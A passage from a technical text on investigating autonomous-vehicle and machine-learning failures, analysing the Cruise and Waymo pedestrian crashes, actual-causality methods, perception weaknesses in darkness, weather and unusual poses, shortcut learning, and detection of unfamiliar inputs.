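For a simple case, an equation can replace the simulator. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, and would reach a pedestrian in 1.2 seconds if it kept its speed. It is then 21.5 metres away. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v*₀ has, after a distance *d*, a speed *v* given by

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

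If the car brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at 4.4 metres per second, or about 10 miles per hour. If the software waits one second before braking, the car travels 17.9 metres at full speed and has 3.6 metres left in which to slow down. It then hits her at 16.4 metres per second, or about 37 miles per hour. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so the car has about 6 per cent of its original energy left at impact in the first case and 84 per cent in the second.

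The answer is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If the car brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop about a metre and a half short of the pedestrian, but at 6 it would hit her at about 18 miles per hour. The equation also leaves out the pedestrian's movement. The braking car would arrive about 0.7 seconds later than one that never braked. In that time she could walk another metre, which might or might not take her out of its path.

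### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators, and Exponent to find the technical cause. It published both reports in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), but redacted much of the technical annex as confidential. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) noted that Exponent had a reputation for working with defendants.

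Exponent inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's engineers, and reviewed the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's visualisation program. Its published methods do not mention rerunning the software with changed inputs. Exponent based its conclusions about what might have happened on stopping-distance calculations and research on human reaction times.

The Cruise car had been waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against her signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. By the time the Nissan hit her, Cruise's software had been tracking her for 35 seconds and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision,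 but it only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, not whether the two might hit each other.

| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | – | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
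| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software requests braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | – | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise said at first that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", according to Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023). But the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit the pedestrian. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who combined the timelines in the two published reports, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the hard braking came after the impact.

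### Why the car moved off again

After a collision, Cruise's software selected a response according to how severe the collision appeared. Its criteria included whether the object was a motor vehicle and which side of the car it had touched. It inferred the side from the object's track just before the impact. At such close range, the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car. The software recorded a side impact and began a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

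The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected the legs briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped again only because its left rear wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

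Exponent attributed what followed to a wrong position in the track, not to the classifier, although the software's label for the pedestrian had come and gone after the Nissan hit her. The collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 cars, according to *NHTSA Recall #23E086000*.

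A replay of this crash would need the original map. With the lane edge corrected, the software might well treat the car's position as acceptable and keep the car there, and investigators could overlook the mistaken detection of a side impact. The replay would also need the calibration files in use that evening. The car had issued a recalibration request for its right front camera that morning, and the work order records sensor cleaning and calibration tests.

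### Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, when the car was 6.55 metres from the point of contact. Koopman correctly concludes that stopping in time was physically possible, but the calculation allows only for the delay in the brakes. The software also needed time to detect her and decide to brake, so it would have had to begin responding before she landed in the lane.

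The Cruise car had reason to react 2.9 seconds before it struck the pedestrian, when the Nissan hit her in full view of its cameras. Reacting then would have left about two seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless states in its summary that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

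Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver in the same position would probably have hit the pedestrian. It assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The Cruise car covered the distance to the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds at nearly constant speed. A car braking to a stop covers only half the ground it would at constant speed, so the braking distance equals what the Cruise car covered in about 0.6 seconds. A driver who responded to the first collision within about 2.3 seconds would therefore have stopped in time, even though the assumed response and braking times add up to at least 3.1 seconds. Exponent's conclusion holds for most of its range of reaction times but not for the fastest. Exponent also notes that some drivers would have missed the first collision altogether because of glare or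 because the pillar beside the windscreen blocked their view.

Koopman starts his counterfactual earlier, when the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's own lane. As she crossed, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had stayed at 5.5 miles per hour for the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, it would have been nearly 5 metres further back and going 8 miles per hour slower when she left the lane.

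Shortly after the crash, the blog post *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023) had made a similar case. It conceded that software would struggle to predict where a person will land after a collision, but argued that the car should have stopped for that reason. This argument seems more persuasive than the dispute over the last 0.78 seconds because it doesn't depend on an extremely fast reaction. A crash that can't be avoided in its last second may still be avoidable if the car responds several seconds earlier.

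### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. The company says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The post does not name the paper in which the model appeared, or state how quickly the modelled driver reacts or how hard they brake.

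The braking equation shows roughly how much the result depends on these assumptions. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 miles per hour corresponds to starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. A computer could plausibly react that much faster, but 0.3 seconds is also small compared with the variation among human drivers, so a modest change in the assumed reaction time would considerably change the result.

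The "same situation" also includes the approach speed of 17 miles per hour. According to the equation, a driver approaching at 12 miles per hour, with the same reaction time and braking as in Waymo's comparison, would have stopped before reaching the girl or touched her at about 2 miles per hour if she had appeared at the same distance. Waymo's comparison may be accurate about the emergency, but it doesn't establish whether a careful driver would have been going 17.

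Federal regulators are examining this question. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. The agency also planned to look at how Waymo's system is meant to behave near schools and whether it keeps to speed limits. The NTSB began a separate safety investigation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the collision in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour stretch. It confirms the speed of 17 miles per hour but doesn't give the speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 still comes only from Waymo.

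The two agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, reported that the SUV was queued at a stop sign and that the girl had just got out of the car behind it. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time gives a driver some reason to expect children, and a model of human driving might or might not include this expectation.

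In September 2026 the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its evaluation either, although its usual eight-month target passed at the end of that month.

### But-for causes

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the San Francisco accident would not have happened but for the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this definition to the philosopher David Lewis. The definition is a natural fit for replays, in which investigators remove one factor and see whether the outcome still occurs.

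Koopman calls Quinn Emanuel's statement "narrowly true". An accident usually has many but-for causes, and naming one does not rule out the others. The dragging had at least two within Cruise's own system. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal impact, and it would presumably have treated its position as acceptable and stayed there if the map had been right. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the mislabelled lane a contributing factor, though the but-for test does not rank one above the other.

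The test fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the car from the braking calculation, again at 40 miles per hour and 1.2 seconds from a pedestrian, has the same two rules as Uber's test car in Tempe: the one-second delay and the restriction of hard braking to collisions it can prevent entirely. When the restriction rules out hard braking, the car slows gently, say at 2 metres per second squared. Here the car needs 22.8 metres to stop under hard braking and has only 21.5, so the restriction applies.

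| Rules in force | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| Both | 39 |
| Only the restriction on hard braking | 34 |
| Only the one-second delay | 37 |
| Neither | 10 |

If the harm is defined as an impact at more than 30 miles per hour, removing either rule alone does not prevent it, so neither rule is a but-for cause. Yet removing both would reduce the impact speed to 10 miles per hour. An investigator who changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither rule mattered much, and a company could defend each rule by arguing that the other would have led to the harm anyway.

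### Actual causality

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causality that deals with such cases. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine how some variables depend on others. Let *D* be 1 if the delay is in force, *R* be 1 if the restriction is in force, and *H* be 1 if the harm occurs. In the example,

*H* = *D* or *R*

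In the actual case *D* and *R* are both 1, and setting *D* to 0 leaves *H* at 1. Halpern and Pearl also allow the investigator to change other variables and then test whether the harm depends on *D*. With *R* set to 0, the harm occurs only if *D* is 1, so the delay is an actual cause. The restriction is an actual cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's later version of the definition counts the two together as the cause and each of them as part of it. The difference matters little in practice, because an engineer has to remove both under either version.

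This freedom to change other variables needs a limit, or the test would count too many events as causes. In an example of Lewis's, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw might seem to be a cause too. Halpern and Pearl exclude it by requiring that a cause still produce the outcome when other facts keep their actual values, such as the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. Suzy's throw meets the requirement because her rock still breaks the bottle when Billy's throw is removed.

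A related measure gives each factor a degree of responsibility of 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest set of factors, including that one, that investigators must change together to change the outcome. Each braking rule in the example has a responsibility of one half. The mistaken side impact and the mislabelled lane in San Francisco each have a responsibility of 1, assuming that correcting either would have kept the car still. The measure does not capture blame, since it takes no account of what anyone knew or should have done.

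### A test on simulated crashes

Researchers had already applied this framework to image classifiers by looking for the smallest set of pixels that still produces the original label when the program blacks out the rest. In principle, this could show whether a label such as "bicycle" came from the bicycle or from the background. Elimelech and colleagues extended the method to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with round obstacles. They generated 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles, and searched for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce each crash with the others removed. They call such a set a sufficient explanation.

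To adapt the method from pictures to a car, the researchers kept the shape of the track fixed and allowed only obstacles that the car's lidar had observed to form part of an explanation, since an obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have influenced the steering. They also counted a crash as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle as before. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different way, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. Any investigator who uses counterfactual tests must similarly decide which outcomes count as the same. If earlier braking turns a collision at 37 miles per hour into one at 10, a test that records only whether a collision occurred would show no effect.

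The most reliable method tries every combination of observed obstacles, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional obstacle. The researchers compared it with a faster method that uses random trials to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash, adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and then removes any that aren't needed to reproduce it. The table gives the median results with 200 random trials, which the researchers considered the most efficient number.

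| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Simulations, trying every combination | Simulations, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster method found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case. It needed fewer simulations than the exhaustive search only on the more crowded tracks. With 100 random trials instead of 200, it needed slightly more, even with 15 obstacles on the track. Without the final step of discarding obstacles, it took just over 200 simulations, but the explanations grew to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles.

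The results are encouraging, but they come from a simple simulator in which the same obstacles always produce the same drive. A real crash involves other road users, noisy sensors and software that may not behave the same way twice, and simulating one takes far more computing. The method identifies which obstacles led to the crash, but it doesn't explain why the network steered badly around them.

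A more basic limitation is that the researchers computed only sufficient explanations. In the example of the two braking rules, either rule is enough to cause a severe impact, so the smallest sufficient explanation contains just one of them. If a company removed only that rule, its car would still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 miles per hour. Elimelech and colleagues leave necessary explanations for future work. These are the smallest sets whose removal prevents the failure, and in this example the set would include both rules.

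## Controlled experiments on unfamiliar conditions

A replay starts from one recorded scene, so it can show what led to a particular error but not whether the same factor causes errors in general. Researchers test that with controlled experiments, in which they change one property of the input, such as lighting or an object's orientation, keep everything else the same, and compare error rates over many examples.

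To test whether darkness caused a classifier to miss a pedestrian, an investigator needs pairs of images that differ only in lighting. Suppose the classifier misses 10 of 100 pedestrians by day and 40 of the same 100 at night. Of the 40 it missed at night, it must have found at least 30 by day. If the pedestrian in the accident resembles those in the test, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that the classifier would have found that person in daylight. Much of the difficulty in using laboratory results lies in meeting this condition.

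### Why confidence can mislead

If a log shows a wrong label with a high confidence, it is tempting to conclude that the input was an ordinary one. The softmax function doesn't justify this. Suppose the raw scores for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle are 4, 1 and 0. The probability of a pedestrian is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.60 / (54.60 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.94

The classifier calculates each raw score as a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the image. A life-sized figure on an advertisement may have enough of a pedestrian's features to produce the same scores of 4, 1 and 0, even if the training data included no such advertisements. The classifier would then report a pedestrian with the same 94 per cent confidence.

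Unfamiliar inputs can produce higher confidence than familiar ones. If every feature is twice as strong and the sums have no constant term, the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 99.7 per cent. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that in a common type of network, confidence approaches 100 per cent as almost any input is scaled up.

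### Unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested five image classifiers and 24 people on pictures of 51 kinds of object, rendered from 3D models without a background, both upright and rotated. Each picture came with a choice of two labels, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. The classifiers got 99.6 per cent of the upright objects right and 67.1 per cent of the rotated ones. People got 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects right with unlimited time, but 69.8 per cent when the picture disappeared after 40 milliseconds.

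Synthetic pictures without backgrounds are themselves unusual, so the researchers also tested the classifiers on objects turned by only 10 degrees. The classifiers still identified between 91 and 100 per cent of these correctly, which suggests that the larger rotations caused most of the fall in accuracy.

The figure of 67.1 per cent understates accuracy on random poses, because the researchers chose almost half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another classifier, EfficientNet. The five classifiers averaged 80.0 per cent on poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2 per cent on the others. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5 per cent of random poses, so weighting the two averages accordingly gives roughly 76 per cent, still a large fall.

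Vision-language models varied much more. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7 per cent of the rotated objects right, almost the same as people, while Claude 3 Opus got 45.8 per cent. Both models now have successors, and newer tests are harder. According to *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), vision-language models can recognise a rotated image but cannot predict from the original how it will look when rotated. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on the letter E from eye charts, turned in different directions. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the same direction, usually that of the ordinary right-facing E. This is consistent with models defaulting to the most common orientation in their training data when they are unsure.

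Training can remove some of these weaknesses. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten designs for classifying point clouds, the kind of data a lidar produces. After training to ignore rotation, an ordinary network and one designed for that purpose both averaged 82.3 per cent on 15 kinds of corrupted data. An investigator who finds that a classifier fails on rotated objects should therefore probably examine its training before its design.

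Whether a weakness matters depends on how people install the system. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) turned robots' camera images upside down and found that strong models lost much of their accuracy, but notes that engineers normally control how a robot's cameras are mounted. Weak models lost little because they had little accuracy to begin with, so a small drop alone does not show that a model is robust. Cameras high above the street are a more realistic problem. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a standard detector found only 43 per cent of the pedestrians in one scene filmed from above and 26 per cent in another.

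Ordinary differences in posture affect whether detectors find pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of the pedestrians on average. They missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 percentage points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). They also missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. When something hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by about 21 points, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head.

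The first of these weaknesses affects people who are particularly at risk, because a person crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. But the study compares different people, not the same person in two positions, so something that accompanies the posture could be responsible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with only the larger figures, which makes distance an unlikely explanation, but crowding or lighting could still play a part. Rarity alone doesn't explain the detectors' failures either. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 points more often than people with bent elbows.

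The threshold made a larger difference than posture did. YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.9 per cent of pedestrians with no threshold and 62.0 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, which its developers had trained specifically on pedestrians, missed 1.2 per cent and 10.8 per cent under the same conditions. A published miss rate is therefore of little use to an investigator who doesn't know the threshold the car used.

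### Weather and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and then tested them in other conditions. They measured mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Averaged over four categories, the score fell from its clear-day level by 50 to 63 per cent at night, 19 to 35 per cent in rain, 16 to 24 per cent in snow and at most 3 per cent in fog. For YOLO11m, the best detector on clear days, results varied greatly between categories.

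| Category | Fall in fog | Fall in rain | Fall in snow | Fall at night | Labelled objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |

The average gives each category equal weight, so much of its fall at night comes from 57 buses and 22 trucks. The change for people is smaller but more reliable.

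The clear scenes came from BDD100K, which was filmed in the United States, and the others from ACDC, which was filmed in Switzerland. The roads, vehicles and cameras therefore changed along with the weather and lighting. Scores hardly fell on the fog scenes, which are also Swiss, so the change of country probably doesn't explain the large fall at night. It may explain some of the trouble with buses in rain and snow, because the fog scenes contain only 23 buses, too few to rule this out.

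Mahin and colleagues also measured whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted the detections into groups *B*ₘ of similar confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct detections in each group, and averaged the gaps over all *N* detections:

Expected calibration error = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

The error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. The errors of the three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and were slightly lower at night than on clear days.

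This calculation leaves out the objects that a detector misses, because they have no confidence score. When YOLO11m reported a person, it was right 75 per cent of the time on clear days and 74 per cent at night. Its confidence remained a good guide to the detections it made, but it found only 36 per cent of the labelled people at night, compared with 55 per cent on clear days. Many of the people it missed at night were probably far away.

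Lowering the threshold at night might catch some of these people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can do this without causing too many false alarms. It also notes that most studies of bad weather report scores that combine results from many thresholds, and that collections of real images are still small. Foggy Driving, a well-known set of foggy scenes, has 101 images.

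### Clothing on a test track

A track test covers the whole system from sensor to brakes. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the track in the dark. It varied the dummy's clothes and the lighting at the crosswalk, where federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars using low-beam headlights.

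| Car | Lighting | Black clothes | Black clothes with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

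Two of the outfits differed only in the reflective strips. Under 20 lux of lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent when the dummy wore plain black and did not slow at all when the strips were added, so the strips must have caused the failure in this test. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the dummy in only one trial, so the strips are not a problem for every system.

IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect. The bright moving lines may have hidden the outline of a person, the reflected headlights may have overexposed the camera, or the software may have detected something and then discarded it under a written rule. An engineer would need the software's internal log to choose among these explanations. Reasoning from common sense is also risky, because in the tests with white clothing the Honda did better with 10 lux of lighting than with 20.

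AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found similar effects in four newer cars. At night, high-visibility clothing improved some cars' responses and stopped others from detecting the dummy at all. By day, the cars avoided a dummy in such clothing 95 per cent of the time. With ordinary clothing at night, they avoided 60 per cent of collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test. A result from one model year can be badly out of date for another, so an investigator should test the version of the system that was in the car at the time of the failure.

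### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning means that a classifier relies on a cue that merely accompanies a category, as snow accompanied the bears in the National Academies' example. Zech and colleagues' *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) describes a well-known medical case. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent were labelled "pneumonia", and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent were. A network could identify an X-ray's source in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

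Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps a lot in predicting pneumonia if one hospital has so many more cases. The researchers scored predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.86. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only about 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

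The network may have scored lower in Indiana because patients and equipment differ there, rather than because it used a shortcut. The researchers therefore assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the network's score rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed little besides how useful the shortcut was.

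An investigator can use the same approach on a finished classifier by varying the cue and the category independently. For the bears and dogs, this means testing the classifier on pictures of each animal on both snow and grass. If the label changes with the ground while the animal stays the same, the classifier has wrongly learned to rely on the ground. People can also exploit such weaknesses to evade a classifier.

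Models can sometimes score well on a test set by using a shortcut. *Every9D-22M* (2026), which introduces a large collection of everyday objects, found that an older collection, ImageNet3D, mostly shows objects from the side, as ordinary photographs do. Models trained on more varied viewpoints did considerably worse at judging orientation on ImageNet3D. A high score on it therefore partly reflects a bias toward ordinary camera angles, which may be no use to a robot that looks down at a table.

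### Splitting a fall in accuracy by cause

When a system's accuracy falls in use, several things have often changed at once. Suppose a camera system is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at night, and the share of night images rises from 10 to 50 per cent after the operator extends its hours. Its accuracy before the change was

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent

If the accuracy by day and at night stayed the same, the new mix alone would give

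0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent

But the operator observes 75 per cent. Of the 17.5-point fall, 10 points come from the mix and 7.5 from something else. More night-time training images might help with both, but an operator who blamed the whole fall on the longer hours would never look for the second cause.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general formula. Let *ℓ* be the loss, which here is the error rate, and let *Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) be the expected loss on an input *x* before and after the change. With E₀ and E₁ as averages over the old and new data,

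E₁[*ℓ*] − E₀[*ℓ*] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

In the example, the change in inputs raises the error rate from 7.5 to 17.5 per cent, and the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes raises it further to 25 per cent. The same calculation works for a hospital's sepsis model, with different groups of patients in place of day and night.

The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the operator finds that accuracy is now 93 per cent by day and 57 per cent at night, which averages 75 per cent under the new mix. With the old mix, these accuracies would have given 89.4 per cent. Changing the accuracies first and the mix second therefore attributes only 3.1 points to the accuracies and 14.4 to the mix. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) averages over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values,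 which here gives 12.2 points for the mix and 5.3 for the accuracies. This is a fair convention for dividing the drop, but it doesn't establish which change was really responsible, because each change increased the effect of the other.

When there are too many conditions to count separately, analysts can reweight the old data to match the new. In the example, each old night image would count five times as much (0.5 / 0.1) and each old day image about 0.56 times as much (0.5 / 0.9). Analysts cannot use reweighting to estimate how the classifier performs in conditions missing from the old data, as snow might be.

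A model whose parameters are frozen cannot wear out, so the remaining 7.5 points in the example need another explanation. They might come from a dirty lens, rain on most of the new nights, or a careless new group of annotators. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns models of credit risk, first tests for a changed mix and then for other changes in the inputs. It attributes the remainder to "intrinsic model degradation", which would be misleading for a frozen model. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), poor labels in the test data caused part of an apparent weakness in recognising beds.

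The remainder could also be due to chance. An accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points if it is measured on 400 images and about 6 points if it is measured on 50, so a gap of 7.5 points would be weak evidence of a real difference with only 50 images.

If the company also replaced the model, that is another possible cause. *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of new software from that of new data, but it calculates an upper limit on the change in performance, not each factor's exact share. *ShapShift* (2026) reviews other methods and finds that they rely on assumptions about causes or on expert knowledge, or give only a coarse division.

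### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in use

Software can check for out-of-distribution inputs while the system runs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) proposed a simple check that flags an input when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. This works better than chance, but it would accept an unfamiliar object that the classifier assigned to a known class with a probability of 94 per cent.

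Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the raw scores instead, computing log(Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)). For scores of 4, 1 and 0, this is about 4.1. If all three scores are 8 lower, the softmax probabilities stay the same but this value falls to about −3.9, a sign that the input fits none of the categories well. But if an unfamiliar object also produces scores of 4, 1 and 0, no check that uses only these scores can tell it from a pedestrian.

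Other checks compare the input itself with the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied one called SafeML to a traffic-sign classifier in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follows one with a human driver. SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance between the colours in the camera image and those in the training images, which is the smallest average shift that would turn the first set of values into the second. It then uses repeated random sampling to estimate the probability that chance would produce a distance at least as large. If that probability is 1 per cent or less for red, green or blue, SafeML flags the image as unreliable.

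The flag is one input to a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities, and doesn't stop the vehicle by itself. The other inputs are the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensor data. The network selects one of six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the classifier, in which the vehicle falls back on a simpler kind of cruise control.

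Even when it works as intended, such a check will wrongly flag between 1 and 3 per cent of ordinary images, because it looks at three colours. At ten images per second, that is between 6 and 18 false flags per minute, unless the software waits for several in a row. The check can also miss unfamiliar objects, since a boulder might have much the same colours as a car. An accident log with no flags is therefore only weak evidence that the input was familiar.

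### Grouping failures and tracing them to training data

A company with thousands of recorded failures needs to know which ones share a cause. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated the search for shared causes in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. A vision-language model receives a few frames from before and after each failure and writes a probable cause. A second model sorts these explanations into groups several times, combines the results, and assigns each failure to one or more groups.

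The researchers first tried the method on videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, where experts had already identified the causes of the failures. The groups covered all eight of the experts' categories. The individual explanations were less accurate. Another language model judged that they matched the experts' explanations in 76 per cent of the simulated videos and 57 per cent of the real ones. Sensible groups can therefore contain many wrong explanations, so an investigator should check the explanation for a particular accident before relying on it.

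A second trial provided better evidence that the groups were real. A robot that navigated simulated offices by camera often hit thin objects and blank walls. When Gupta and colleagues collected more training examples in places with these obstacles, the robot's failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent. When they spread the same number of examples evenly, it fell only to 34 per cent.

They also gave groups of car crashes to a model that detects signs of danger in dashcam videos. They scored it by F1, which combines missed threats and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On videos from an unfamiliar collection, the model scored 77.9 with the groups and 69.6 without them. A conventional classifier trained on labelled crash videos scored 65.3 on familiar videos and 25.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A monitor that is a learned classifier may therefore fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the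 system it checks.

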